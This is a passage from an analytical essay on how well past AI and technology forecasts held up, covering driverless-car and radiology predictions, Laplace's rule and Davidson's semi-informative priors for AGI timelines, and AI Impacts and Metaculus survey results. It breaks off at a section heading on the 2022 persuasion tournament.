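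| Ford, August 2016 | A ride-hailing service using cars with no steering wheel or pedals | 2021 | Missed; Argo AI, the developer Ford backed, closed in 2022 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Missed; Tesla began selling rides in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

Paid driverless rides are now an ordinary business in some cities. Waymo, which began as Google's car project, reported in February 2026 that it provided more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Baidu runs a similar service in several Chinese cities. Waymo's fleet is still only a few thousand cars, far short of the million Musk predicted, and the cars stay within areas the company has prepared for. Remote staff advise them when they get stuck.

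Driving, like radiology, involves more than recognising objects. A car must also predict what other people will do, and its maker has to show that it almost never makes a serious mistake. A test on 1,500 photographs was enough for ImageNet, but serious crashes are far rarer than wrong labels. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. If a company's cars had the same rate, their chance of driving n hundred million miles without a fatal crash would be e⁻ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when n is 3. A company would therefore need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to be reasonably sure that its cars were safer than human drivers, far more than a demonstration on public roads in 2012 or 2016 covered.

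### Late or false

Hinton told Lohr in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. A year later he still expected AI to do nearly all the image reading eventually. Asked whether there would be more or fewer radiologists than today, he said he didn't know for sure. Knowable Magazine partly agrees with him, on the grounds that doctors now work with programs that match or outperform them on some tasks.

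This defence is reasonable, but a forecast that AI will "eventually" read nearly all scans has no date, so it can't be proved wrong. It also differs from the forecast people acted on. Whether Hinton was early or wrong, a student who ignored his advice in 2016 could by now have worked as a radiologist for several years.

The evidence increasingly suggests that predictions about driving were too early rather than wrong altogether. If Brin's promise required a car without a safety driver, it came true about three years after its deadline. Companies went from offering no public driverless rides to hundreds of thousands a week. Musk's forecast is harder to defend as merely early, because he expected a software update to turn customers' existing cars into robotaxis. Waymo's success with a different kind of car doesn't show that this would work.

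The comparable measure for radiology is the share of scans that no doctor reads before the result goes to the patient. In the United States that share is still tiny. If it starts to rise, and doctors spend less time reading each remaining scan, Hinton's prediction is coming true late. If programs keep improving on tests for another decade and neither number changes, he was wrong about what keeps radiologists at work. The number of radiologists is a poor guide because it could keep growing even after programs had taken over most of the reading.

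Gans compares radiologists to the canary in a coal mine and thinks their survival should make people more confident that AI won't displace workers elsewhere. But their survival shows only that AI hasn't displaced them so far. It would be more informative to know whether programs can already read the scans and only the law keeps doctors involved. In the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, a commenter proposes testing whether deep learning will be able to replace radiologists completely by November 2026, leaving aside any legal requirement for a doctor. Settling that would take trials in which programs and radiologists separately read the scans of ordinary patients at hospitals that hadn't supplied the training data. Only 0.3 percent of the radiology tools have registered prospective trials, so researchers have very little evidence of this kind.

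## Choosing a reference class for the date of a breakthrough

Hinton based his five-year forecast for radiology on what he knew about neural networks. A forecaster taking the outside view would have started from how long comparable problems took to solve. Image classification is an obvious case to include, because it was hard, people worked on it for decades, and it was eventually solved. But there is no single answer to how long it took, and even if forecasters agreed on one, estimating the odds for another problem from this one case would take more assumptions than it might seem.

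### How long image classification took

The time to a breakthrough in image classification could be counted from 1957, when Rosenblatt began work on the perceptron, or from 1966, the year of Papert's memo. AI Impacts counted from 1998, the year of LeNet-5. The breakthrough could be dated to 1996, when NCR's cheque readers went into use, or to 2001, when Paul Viola and Michael Jones showed that an ordinary computer could find faces in live video. Most people would date it to AlexNet's win in 2012 or to human-level top-5 error in 2015.

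*Years from each start to each end*

| End | From 1957 | From 1966 | From 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheque reading, 1996 | 39 | 30 | – |
| Face detection, 2001 | 44 | 35 | 3 |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 55 | 46 | 14 |
| Human-level top-5 error, 2015 | 58 | 49 | 17 |

The top two entries in the last column are meaningless, since the cheque readers came before LeNet-5 and the face detector used little from it. The other ten range from 14 to 58 years.

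None of these is the true figure, because the answer depends on the task. Machines could read bank cheques in 1996, but they could not yet classify the pictures in a photo library. The start date is harder to choose. An early date includes years in which nobody had a computer that could store many photographs, let alone learn from them, while a late one can make almost any breakthrough look quick. Counting from the first ImageNet contest, for example, machines took only five years to reach human level on ImageNet.

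### Laplace's rule

Pierre-Simon Laplace, a French mathematician, proposed a way to estimate a probability from a record in which every outcome was the same. Suppose you know only that the sun has risen on each of the last N days. Three sunrises don't justify certainty about a fourth, even though the sun rose on 100 percent of the days observed. Laplace assumed that the sun has some fixed chance of rising each day, and that before the first day every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance that it rises tomorrow is then (N + 1) ÷ (N + 2). This is the share of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

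For an unsolved problem, each past year of work counts as a failed trial. After n failed trials, the chance of success in the next year is 1 ÷ (n + 2).

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, tried this on artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. Counting from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, there had been 64 failures by 2020, so the chance for the next year was 1 in 66. The chance of failing in all 16 years to 2036 was

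65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 = 80 percent

That leaves a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson doesn't believe this number. The same rule would have given the founders of AI a 50 percent chance of success in their first year and 91 percent within ten years, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed right away. If the starting odds are far too high, 64 failures won't bring them down far enough. The answer also depends on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. The chance of success in the first decade is 83 percent with two-year trials and 99 percent with monthly trials.

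The rule also underlies the common shortcut of expecting something that has lasted Y years to last about another Y. Davidson gives the counterexample of a building that has stood for a month. Nobody should expect it to come down next month, because most buildings last much longer than that.

### Davidson's version of the rule

Davidson keeps the idea of repeated trials but makes four choices explicit:

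- The first-trial probability, p, is the chance of success on the first attempt. Laplace's rule sets it at one half.
- The number of virtual successes, v, controls how fast failures reduce the odds. With a low v they fall quickly.
- The start date is the point before which failures say little about the chance of success afterwards.
- The trial definition could be a year, or some amount of research or computing.

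After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 ÷ (1/p + n/v)

If p is 1/100 and 50 years pass without success, the chance for the next year falls to 1 in 150 with v = 1, and only to 1 in 105 with v = 10. With v = 0.1 it falls to 1 in 600. Davidson thinks this is far too big a change, because 50 failures are not very surprising if each year had only a 1 percent chance of success. He prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1 and mostly uses 1.

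With one virtual success, there is a simple formula for the chance of success within the next m trials. The chance that the next trial fails is

1 − 1 ÷ (1/p + n) = (1/p − 1 + n) ÷ (1/p + n)

For the trial after that, n is one larger, so the chance of failure is (1/p + n) ÷ (1/p + n + 1). When you multiply the two, the top of the second fraction cancels the bottom of the first. The same happens at every further step, and after m trials only the first top and the last bottom are left. The chance that all m trials fail is therefore (1/p − 1 + n) ÷ (1/p − 1 + n + m), and the chance that at least one succeeds is

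m ÷ (1/p − 1 + n + m)

For AGI by 2036 with p = 1/300, this is 16 ÷ (299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2 percent.

### Four reference classes for AGI

Almost everything now depends on p, which Davidson estimates from four reference classes.

| Reference class | First-trial probability, per year | Davidson's view of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic 1/50 | Most informative |
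| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

For the most informative class, Davidson lists 11 successes, with a median time to completion of 75 years. After allowing for the failures missing from that list, he settles on a 25 percent chance of success within a century, which corresponds to p = 1/300. He uses the class of technologies under development to check the method. If scientists are pursuing ten transformative technologies and each is given a high chance of success, the rule predicts that many will arrive every decade. Davidson expects fewer than half a technology in ten years, so the chance given to each can't be high.

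The conjectures have the best data, which AI Impacts collected, but proving a theorem isn't much like building AGI. Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. He picks 1/300, within a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

Counting calendar years as trials gives about a 4 percent chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson gets higher figures by counting research or computing instead, and allows an initial 10 percent chance that AGI is impossible. His overall estimate is 8 percent, with a range from 1 to 18 percent. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated summary, gives 4 percent as his first-trial probability, but that is the calendar-year result for 2036. Using 4 percent as the first-trial probability, with years as trials, would give 15 percent by 2036.

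Davidson also calculated that if AGI hadn't arrived by the end of 2025, his 8 percent estimate would fall to 4.6 percent. That year has passed without a program that meets his definition, but 4.6 percent would be a strange forecast today because the method deliberately leaves out everything AI programs have learned to do. Davidson lists this among its weaknesses.

### Vision as seen from the end of 2011

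Image classification allows a small test because the date of the breakthrough is known. Counting from 1966, 46 years had passed without one by the end of 2011. The formula gives the chance of a breakthrough in any of the next four years, and the other columns show the results for different starting years.

*Chance of success in 2012–2015, in percent, by start date*

| First-trial probability | 1957 | 1966 | 1998 | 2010 |
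|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/300 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1/50 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 6.7 | 7.8 | 21 | 57 |

The start date hardly matters when p is low, because a forecaster who expected a long wait learns little from a few dozen failures. Davidson found the same for AGI, where moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raised the estimate only from 4.2 to 4.8 percent. With Laplace's rule, by contrast, the start date changes the estimate more than eightfold.

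Counting from 1966, even Laplace's rule gave a chance of less than 8 percent, and programs then passed the trained labeller in early 2015. This doesn't show that the method failed, because events with a 4 percent chance happen one time in 25. A forecaster who gave many events that chance and never saw one happen would be setting the odds too high.

The result is more useful for comparing the three values of p from the beginning. As of 1966, the chance that the wait would end in 2012–2015 was 2.1 percent under p = 1/50, 1.0 percent under p = 1/300 and 0.2 percent under Laplace's rule. The case therefore favours 1/50 over 1/300 by only two to one, which is close to no evidence. It favours 1/50 over Laplace's rule by about twelve to one, because Laplace's rule gave a 98 percent chance of success before 2012.

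A value of 1/50 gives even odds of success within 49 years, or by the end of 2014, a few weeks before Microsoft's network arrived. Anyone choosing 1/50 today would already know when the network arrived, so the close match is not evidence of good forecasting.

A proper test of the rule needs many problems. If the rule gives each of 25 unsolved problems a 4 percent chance of being solved in the next four years, about one of them should be solved in that time. Davidson would like to run such a test on things that people in 1920 thought would be a big deal in the 20th century, and lists it as future work.

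### Counting research or computing instead of years

A year in which ten people work on a problem probably shouldn't count the same as one in which ten thousand do. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1 percent increase in all the research done so far, measured in researcher-years. He justifies this with a standard economic model of research:

rate of progress = δ × L × A^φ

Here L is the number of researchers, A is the level of the technology, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes whether earlier progress makes new progress easier or harder, and Davidson takes it to be less than 1. A therefore grows as a fixed power of total research, so each 1 percent increase in total research raises A by a fixed percentage. He then assumes that each of these increases in A has the same chance of producing AGI.

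If a field grows at a steady rate, every year contains the same number of trials. Research in the United States grew by about 4.3 percent a year between 1930 and 2014, which gives 4.2 trials a year. AI papers grew by about 11 percent a year, which gives 10.5. Davidson sets p so that the ordinary growth rate of 4.3 percent gives the same answer as before. A year of AI research then counts as about 2.5 ordinary years, and the chance of AGI by 2036 becomes (16 × 2.5) ÷ (299 + 80 × 2.5), or 8 percent.

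The faster growth applies to past failures as well as future attempts. If vision research also grew by 11 percent a year, the 46 failures count as 114 and the four years to come count as 10. The chance of success by 2015 then rises from 1.1 to 2.3 percent with p = 1/300, and from 4.0 to 5.7 percent with p = 1/50.

With this growth of 11 percent a year, the most recent seven years always contain about half of all the research ever done. A commenter in the EA Forum thread *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* concludes that a typical person interested in the date of AGI should expect to be living near the end of the wait, since that is when most such people are alive. The arithmetic is right if the wait ends. But in a growing field that never succeeds, most researchers up to any given time have also worked in recent years, and they could all wrongly draw the same conclusion.

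Computing power makes a larger difference. At the growth rates OpenAI estimated, the computing power used for leading AI systems doubled 23 times from 1966 to 2011, or once every two years. It then doubled 14 times in the next four years. If each doubling counts as two years, those four years count as 28.

*Chance of success in 2012–2015, in percent, counting from 1966*

| First-trial probability | Calendar years | Research growing by 11 percent a year | Computing, with its later growth known |
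|---|---|---|---|
| 1/300 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 7.5 |
| 1/50 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 23 |

Nobody in 2011 could have filled in the last column. A forecaster who expected computing to keep doubling every two years would have got exactly the same figures as with calendar years. Spending also took off partly because AlexNet had won, so filling in the column means using a consequence of the breakthrough to predict it. Davidson faces a similar problem when looking ahead, because he thinks a $100 billion training run is plausible by 2036 only if earlier spending brings impressive results.

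### The reference class problem

Every case belongs to many classes with different base rates. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that this difficulty affects more than just people who define probability as a frequency. People who treat probabilities as degrees of belief still have to decide which facts about the case to base them on.

In 2011, image classification was both a goal of a serious scientific field and an old unsolved problem, like a conjecture. Davidson's lowest figure, 1/3000, gives it a 0.13 percent chance of success by 2015. His figure for conjectures gives 1.8 percent, and his optimistic estimate for scientific fields gives 4.0 percent. The highest result is thirty times the lowest, and more data about any one class wouldn't settle which class to use.

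Forecasters can even disagree about what kind of event the arrival of advanced AI would be. The essay *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* discusses whether advanced AI belongs with technological revolutions such as industrialisation, or with the emergence of a smarter species. Recorded history includes several technological revolutions, but almost nothing is known about how often a smarter species emerges, so the second class can't supply a date.

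Davidson responds by using several classes, weighting them by relevance, and reporting a range. This still requires judgment, but makes it clear where the judgment enters. A range is enough for some purposes. Success by 2015 was unlikely under every class, so a company that had staked everything on it in 2011 would have been reckless. But a funding agency choosing among long shots would need to know whether the chance was closer to 1 in 25 or 1 in 760, which this method can't determine.

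### Cases chosen because they succeeded

People cite image classification because it was solved. A list of famous breakthroughs leaves out the equivalent of Fox's teams that never finished.

Suppose researchers took up 100 hard problems in 1966, all with p = 1/300. Half of the problems should take more than 299 years. After 50 years, researchers will have solved about 14, half of them within 23 years. A historian who studied only those 14 would underestimate the median time for hard problems by a factor of thirteen.

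A forecaster can correct this by keeping the unsolved problems on the list and counting their years as failures. The 100 problems add up to about 4,600 years of work, and 14 were solved, which gives one success per 330 years, close to the true rate. This works only if someone wrote the list before the outcomes were known or can reconstruct it fairly. AI Impacts' collection of conjectures is useful because it includes unsolved ones and the researchers did not explicitly pick conjectures for difficulty.

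No list exists of the AI goals that had the same standing in 1966 as the one in Papert's memo, including those forgotten because nothing came of them. Without one, nobody can say whether the 46 years from the memo to AlexNet were short, typical or long for problems of that kind.

### Arguments against the outside view

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could be catastrophic, accepts the evidence for the outside view in cases like Kahneman's. He argues that it works when the new case resembles the old ones about as closely as they resemble each other, as students' theses do. A new kind of technology has no such close matches, so each side in an argument picks the reference class that suits it and treats the question as settled. Critics call this reference class tennis.

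Kokotajlo wanted to replace the term "outside view" because he thought it had come to cover far too much. People use it for deferring to experts, extending a trend, distrusting anything that sounds strange, and marking down a forecast because earlier ones failed. The research in the tradition of Kahneman's story supports comparison with a set of similar cases, so it doesn't support dismissing an idea as weird and calling that the outside view.

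Both complaints are fair, but they apply only partly to Davidson's method. He names his reference classes and lists what he leaves out, so a critic can change an input and see the effect. He also offers the result as a starting point for people who have further evidence. He says the method isn't worth using when better information exists, such as an announced release date for the next iPhone, or a trend steady enough to extrapolate, like the growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

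Vision in 2011 fell between the two, because it had measured scores but only two years of them. The details of the case included the best evidence available, which was the neural networks' results, and some of the most misleading, such as the limits Karpathy saw in CIFAR-10. At the time, it was hard to tell the good evidence from the misleading evidence. A forecaster who uses a base rate at least avoids being certain in either direction.

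### Whether research consists of trials

Unlike a coin toss, each year of research builds on the one before, so it is odd to give 1966 and 2011 the same chance of producing a program that could name photographs. The assumption of equal chances was plainly false for vision. Even LeCun's small 1989 network would have needed centuries to learn from ImageNet's photographs on the workstation he used, so the chance in 1966 was practically zero.

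Davidson replies that this matters less than it seems. He also built versions in which AGI requires several separate achievements, so that success is nearly impossible at first and becomes more likely later, but kept the chance of AGI within the first century the same. With p = 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4.2 percent in the simple version, 5.4 percent with two achievements and 6.9 percent with a hundred. The figures rise because the probability removed from the early years is moved to later ones. The same correction would slightly raise the 1.1 percent in the vision example.

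The result depends on not knowing how many achievements are left. If a forecaster is sure that three are missing, each independent of the others and each with the 20 percent chance by 2036 that Laplace's rule gives AGI, the chance of having all three by then is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. Many pessimistic forecasts multiply probabilities this way. A vision researcher in 2011 could have listed finding edges, grouping them into parts and naming the object as three unsolved problems, and multiplied their probabilities. AlexNet learned all three together, so they weren't independent, and the estimate would have been much too low.

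Davidson's other reply is to judge the formula by the durations it implies rather than by whether research consists of trials. With one virtual success and p = 1/300, 75 percent of problems remain unsolved after 100 years, half after 299 years, and 3 percent after 10,000. Anyone who finds this spread reasonable for hard research problems can use the formula without believing that each year is literally a random trial. The formula is a poor choice for someone who is confident of a latest possible date, because it always leaves some probability that the breakthrough comes much later.

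A related worry is that the formula would also give odds for turning lead into gold. Davidson agrees, but says the inputs would be different. Alchemists started many centuries earlier, hardly anyone works on the problem now, and a forecaster would have thought it much more likely from the start that the goal was impossible.

### Korzekwa's patterns

Durations aren't the only thing to compare. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, drew on AI Impacts' study of technological jumps to describe what usually happens around a breakthrough. He suggests four patterns:

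- The first version is nearly useless. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a day to send a message of a few sentences and died after three weeks.
- Progress then speeds up. The intensity of artificial light doubled about every ten years before the laser and about every six months for over 15 years after it.
- Less famous advances come shortly before. Electrical discharge lamps and the argon flash, an explosive light source, preceded the laser.
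- Experts disagree until the end. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser thought the winning design would work.

Vision fits three of these patterns well. Progress on ImageNet sped up after AlexNet, neural networks had already set records on smaller tests, and researchers disagreed about them until they won. Vision fits the first pattern less well, because AlexNet was the best program in the world from its first contest. It fits only if we count something like the neocognitron, which could tell apart five digits, as the first version.

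Korzekwa thinks there is roughly a 50 percent chance that at least one of the patterns is mostly wrong, and he hasn't tested them statistically. His examples come mainly from technologies that people had suggested as cases of sudden jumps. He also gives exceptions, such as the first nuclear weapons, which were highly practical, and computer chips, which have improved smoothly through several changes of technology.

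The third pattern is the most promising for dating a breakthrough, because an observer can see the smaller advances before the breakthrough happens. How much they should raise the odds depends on how often no breakthrough follows. Suppose the chance starts at 4 percent, as for vision in 2011, and a record like the one on CIFAR-10 appears in three quarters of the cases where a breakthrough follows within four years and in a tenth of the cases where none does. Out of 100 such problems, 3 would have a record and a breakthrough, and about 10 would have a record but no breakthrough, so seeing a record would raise the chance from 4 to about 24 percent. If the record appeared in half of the cases without a breakthrough, the chance would rise only to 6 percent. Nobody has counted how often such advances occur without a breakthrough, and Korzekwa's examples can't be used to estimate it because they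 are nearly all successes.

The pattern of expert disagreement has the same limitation, because specialists also dispute methods that never work. It is still a good reason not to dismiss a method just because specialists dispute it.

### What a long quiet spell implies

One of two opposite lessons people draw from vision is that a long period without success doesn't imply a long wait ahead. The formula supports this. If the yearly chance of success starts at p = 1/300, 46 years of failure lower it only to 1 in 346 for the next year. If it starts at p = 1/50, they lower it to 1 in 96. Davidson draws the same conclusion for AGI, arguing that the failures up to 2020 can't by themselves justify very low odds. Someone who gives such odds must have thought from the start that the problem would take many centuries, and should defend that belief directly.

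The other lesson is that most periods without a breakthrough continue. The same calculation gave a 96 to 99 percent chance that the four years after 2011 would pass without success. A forecaster who predicted at the end of every year from 1966 to 2014 that computers would not match people within four years would have been right 45 times out of 49.

These two lessons are compatible because both follow from a yearly chance that is small and barely shrinks. They matter for different decisions. A company planning a product for 2013 could reasonably have ignored the possibility of a breakthrough. For a student starting a thirty-year career in hand-designed image descriptors in 2011, the chance that the field's central problem would be solved before retirement was 8 percent with p = 1/300 and 24 percent with p = 1/50.

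## How past AI forecasts scored

People have been forecasting AI for almost seventy years, and many of the dates they predicted have passed. A reader could use the errors in those forecasts to correct today's, but only if the errors were usually in the same direction. Today's dates would move later if past forecasters expected too much, or earlier if they expected too little.

### Collections of old predictions

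In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 published predictions of when machines would match human intelligence. Both experts and non-experts most often predicted a date 15 to 25 years ahead. According to a joke known as Platt's law, the predicted date is always 30 years away. In his 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander suggests three reasons people like to predict dates that far ahead: nobody will ask which current research will produce the result, the date is near enough to interest an audience, and the forecaster will probably have retired by then.

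If people always say "20 years", their answers can't help you predict the date. But the pattern may partly reflect whose forecasts were collected. Muehlhauser sorted 65 forecasts from a later version of the collection. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that one man, Alexander Kruel, conducted in 2011 and 2012. These three sources account for about 70 percent of the forecasts. Muehlhauser lists another 29 as "other", though the total of 65 leaves room for only 19. Also, a forecast of 15 to 25 years made in 2012 comes due between 2027 and 2037, so it hasn't failed yet.

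Muehlhauser found one clear period, from 1956 to about 1973, when AI researchers promised human-level machines, though the usual story is that they have repeatedly made such promises and failed to keep them. By the mid-1970s most researchers seem to have realised how hard the problem was. In 1977 John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI project, said the work ahead would take "five to 500 years", a forecast that can't be proved wrong before 2477.

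The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow job, rather than human-level AI. One of them, R1, configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving it an estimated $40 million a year. The collection contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Senior researchers were also warning one another about hype, and introduced the phrase "AI winter" at a panel discussion in 1984, near the height of the boom. The boom is poor evidence about forecasts of human-level AI because few people were making any.

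How much to adjust today's forecasts depends on which past forecasts you use. Simon said in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. After 66 years they still can't, so he was off by a factor of at least 3.3. In Michie's 1972 survey, the median forecast was that human-level AI was roughly 42 years away. Since 54 years have passed, that forecast is off by a factor of about 1.3 so far. Correcting for Simon's error would turn a current forecast of 20 years into at least 66, while correcting for the survey's would turn it into only 26.

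Neither correction is very convincing. Today's forecasters know about the early failures, and many have presumably allowed for them already, so discounting their forecasts again would count those failures twice. Muehlhauser draws no strong conclusions from the collection. He guesses that he might well have shared the early optimism after less than 15 hours on the subject, spent mostly talking to optimists, but would probably have ended up closer to Shannon's view after more than 40 hours.

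### The milestones of 2016 and 2022

Surveys avoid some of these problems because the organisers choose whom to ask and record everyone's answer. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 responded. They estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, winning at poker and writing a bestselling novel.

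Alexander graded the answers in 2023. He compared the year AI reached each milestone with the median year respondents had given for a 50 percent chance of it. By his count, six milestones came earlier than expected and six later. Respondents expected AI to write a high-school history essay in 2023, and it did. Only one outcome fell outside their 90 percent range. They had been confident that a program would have beaten the best players of the mobile game Angry Birds by then, but none had.

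That result is impressive, but the even split depends on two doubtful grades. In grading the 2016 forecasts, Alexander counts AI as able to build a three-dimensional model from a video and to transcribe speech in many accents, but in his table for the next survey he marks both as not yet achieved. Both are among the six early arrivals, so his stricter grading would leave four early and six late.

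Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording and about 740 respondents, only 45 of whom had taken part before. This time Alexander counts nine milestones that came earlier than expected and none that came later. Three had already happened when respondents answered. For example, the median respondent expected a program to beat top poker players in 2027, but one had done so in 2019. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT reached five more milestones about three months after the survey closed. Respondents had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

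When Alexander was writing in 2023, nine of the 32 milestones had arrived early and none late, but no forecast could have been late yet because the earliest median date was 2024. Better evidence that the forecasts were too slow is that eight of the nine milestones came sooner than respondents had thought even 10 percent likely. If all 32 had just under a 10 percent chance of arriving that soon, about three would have done so on average. But five of the nine came from a single product, so this is closer to one large surprise than to eight separate ones.

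Oddly, the same field looks well calibrated in 2016 and badly calibrated in 2022. Alexander's explanation is that respondents name a wait that sounds right for something hard but not impossible, rather than calculating a date, and that the same wait sounds right whenever they are asked.

His tables support this. In 2016, 15 of the 32 median dates were exactly 2026, ten years ahead. In 2022, 16 were 2027, five years ahead, and another six were 2032, ten years ahead. The typical milestone moved three years later over the six years between the surveys, but it would have moved six years if respondents had given the same wait both times.

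The good score in 2016 may have been partly luck, because someone who predicts "about seven years" for everything will look accurate if many of those things happen about seven years later.

In mathematics, by contrast, the median forecast for when a program would match the top competitors in the Putnam, a very hard American contest for undergraduates, moved from 2051 in the 2016 survey to 2027 in the 2022 survey. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. The contests aren't the same, but this result makes 2051 look decades too late.

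### Dates for high-level machine intelligence

Grace also asked about high-level machine intelligence, which means unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents to the 2016 survey gave this a 50 percent chance of happening by 2061.

Her team has since run three more surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. The latest survey dates from December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian outlet Portfolio, reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

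*Year by which respondents gave a 50 percent chance, with the wait in years*

| Survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | All occupations fully automatable |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 (45) | 2138 (122) |
| 2022 | 2060 (38) | 2164 (142) |
| 2023 | 2047 (24) | 2116 (93) |
| 2024 | 2042 (18) | 2098 (74) |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, gives 2060 for the 2022 survey, while Portfolio gives 2059, a difference that hardly matters.

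The questions behind the two columns describe nearly the same event. If machines can do every task, they can do the tasks in every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but in 2024 it was 56 years later. In 2016 the occupations question came at the end of a list about particular jobs, which may have made respondents think of more obstacles.

Smaller changes in wording also change the answers. Surveys ask some respondents for the year in which the chance reaches 50 percent and others for the chance for particular years. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives a wait of 29 years for those who named years and 46 for those who gave probabilities. Alexander points out a similar mismatch for image classification in 2016. Researchers asked to name a year for even odds said 2020, while those asked for the chance for 2026 said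 50 percent.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds evidence that people have reported the results for tasks, which give the earlier date, far more widely than those for occupations. A newspaper that reported only the occupations results could truthfully say that researchers expect full automation around the end of the century. The paper on the 2016 survey was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

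So the forecast dates are very uncertain, but the change between surveys is harder to dismiss. A wording effect that adds the same number of years to every survey's date can't explain why the date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. A different sample could explain part of the overall shift, because the 2022 respondents had published at two conferences, while the 2024 team invited people from six conferences and journals. The team also thinks it probably reached too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in those places.

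Nobody can score the dates yet, but the revisions give a hint of how good they are. Someone using all the available evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their own next revision, because if they could, they would revise now. The date for tasks has moved earlier three times in a row, which might mean researchers keep adjusting too slowly. But three random moves would all go the same way one time in four, and one of these moves was only a year. The date for occupations moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, and then moved earlier.

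### The Metaculus tournament

Researchers who answer a survey face no penalty for being wrong. Metaculus, a website where people forecast thousands of questions for points, tracks each forecaster's accuracy and gives more weight to those who have done well. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus to run a tournament on AI progress, with prize money. By June 2023, 69 of the tournament's 111 questions had resolved, meaning their answers were known. Prieto (2023) reviewed these 69 in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*.

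For each question, the site's combined forecast gave probabilities for a range of possible values. Suppose the forecast for a test score was a 10 percent chance of less than 60, a 50 percent chance of less than 70 and a 90 percent chance of less than 80. An actual score of 78 would fall between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the forecast. One result means little, but over many questions, half the outcomes should fall above the 50th percentile and a tenth above the 90th. If far more than half fall above the 50th percentile, the forecasts were too low.

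Prieto found no overall bias across all 69 questions, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers on particular topics. They may also have slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the value of technology companies.

Prieto is rightly wary of concluding from these results that AI gets good at tests faster than people expect but affects the world more slowly. Some of the computing questions were about the world's top 500 supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a given six months may depend on when conferences publish. Neither is a good measure of AI's effect on the world.

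The forecasts were also not very accurate. A forecast that treats every value in the relevant range as equally likely scores zero. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.7, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on the site, and about 30 percent of them scored zero or less. When forecasters were too optimistic, they were often far too optimistic. Outcomes fell below the 10th percentile of the forecast more often than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, four times as many outcomes would have fallen between the 10th and the 50th as below the 10th.

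An earlier analysis that Prieto cites covered 64 AI questions that had resolved by July 2021. It found weak, inconclusive evidence that Metaculus users had expected faster progress than occurred. So even on one website, the direction of error may have changed within a few years, or may never have been very stable.

Alexander describes another comparison, covering 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. Metaculus beat Laplace's rule in both groups, but its advantage was about 30 percent smaller on the AI questions. AI may be harder to forecast than other subjects, or the site may have harder questions about it.

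The long-range dates on Metaculus have swung much more. One question is about when an AI system will pass a list of tests that includes a college entrance exam, ambiguous sentences and video games. The forecast started at 2055 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3. Users then added about 15 years to the date, for no reason that Alexander could find. They cut it again in the spring of 2022, after Google published a paper on PaLM, a larger model whose results mostly confirmed existing trends. Alexander estimated that if the 2023 forecast was right, the one from three years earlier was off by 25 years.

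Since then the dates have been steadier. Alexander puts the 2022 dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. In July 2026 Metaculus listed August 2028 for this question and October 2032 for a harder one that also involves assembling a Lego set. Steadier dates are an improvement on moving by 20 years at a time, though they aren't necessarily accurate.

### The 2022 persuasion tournament

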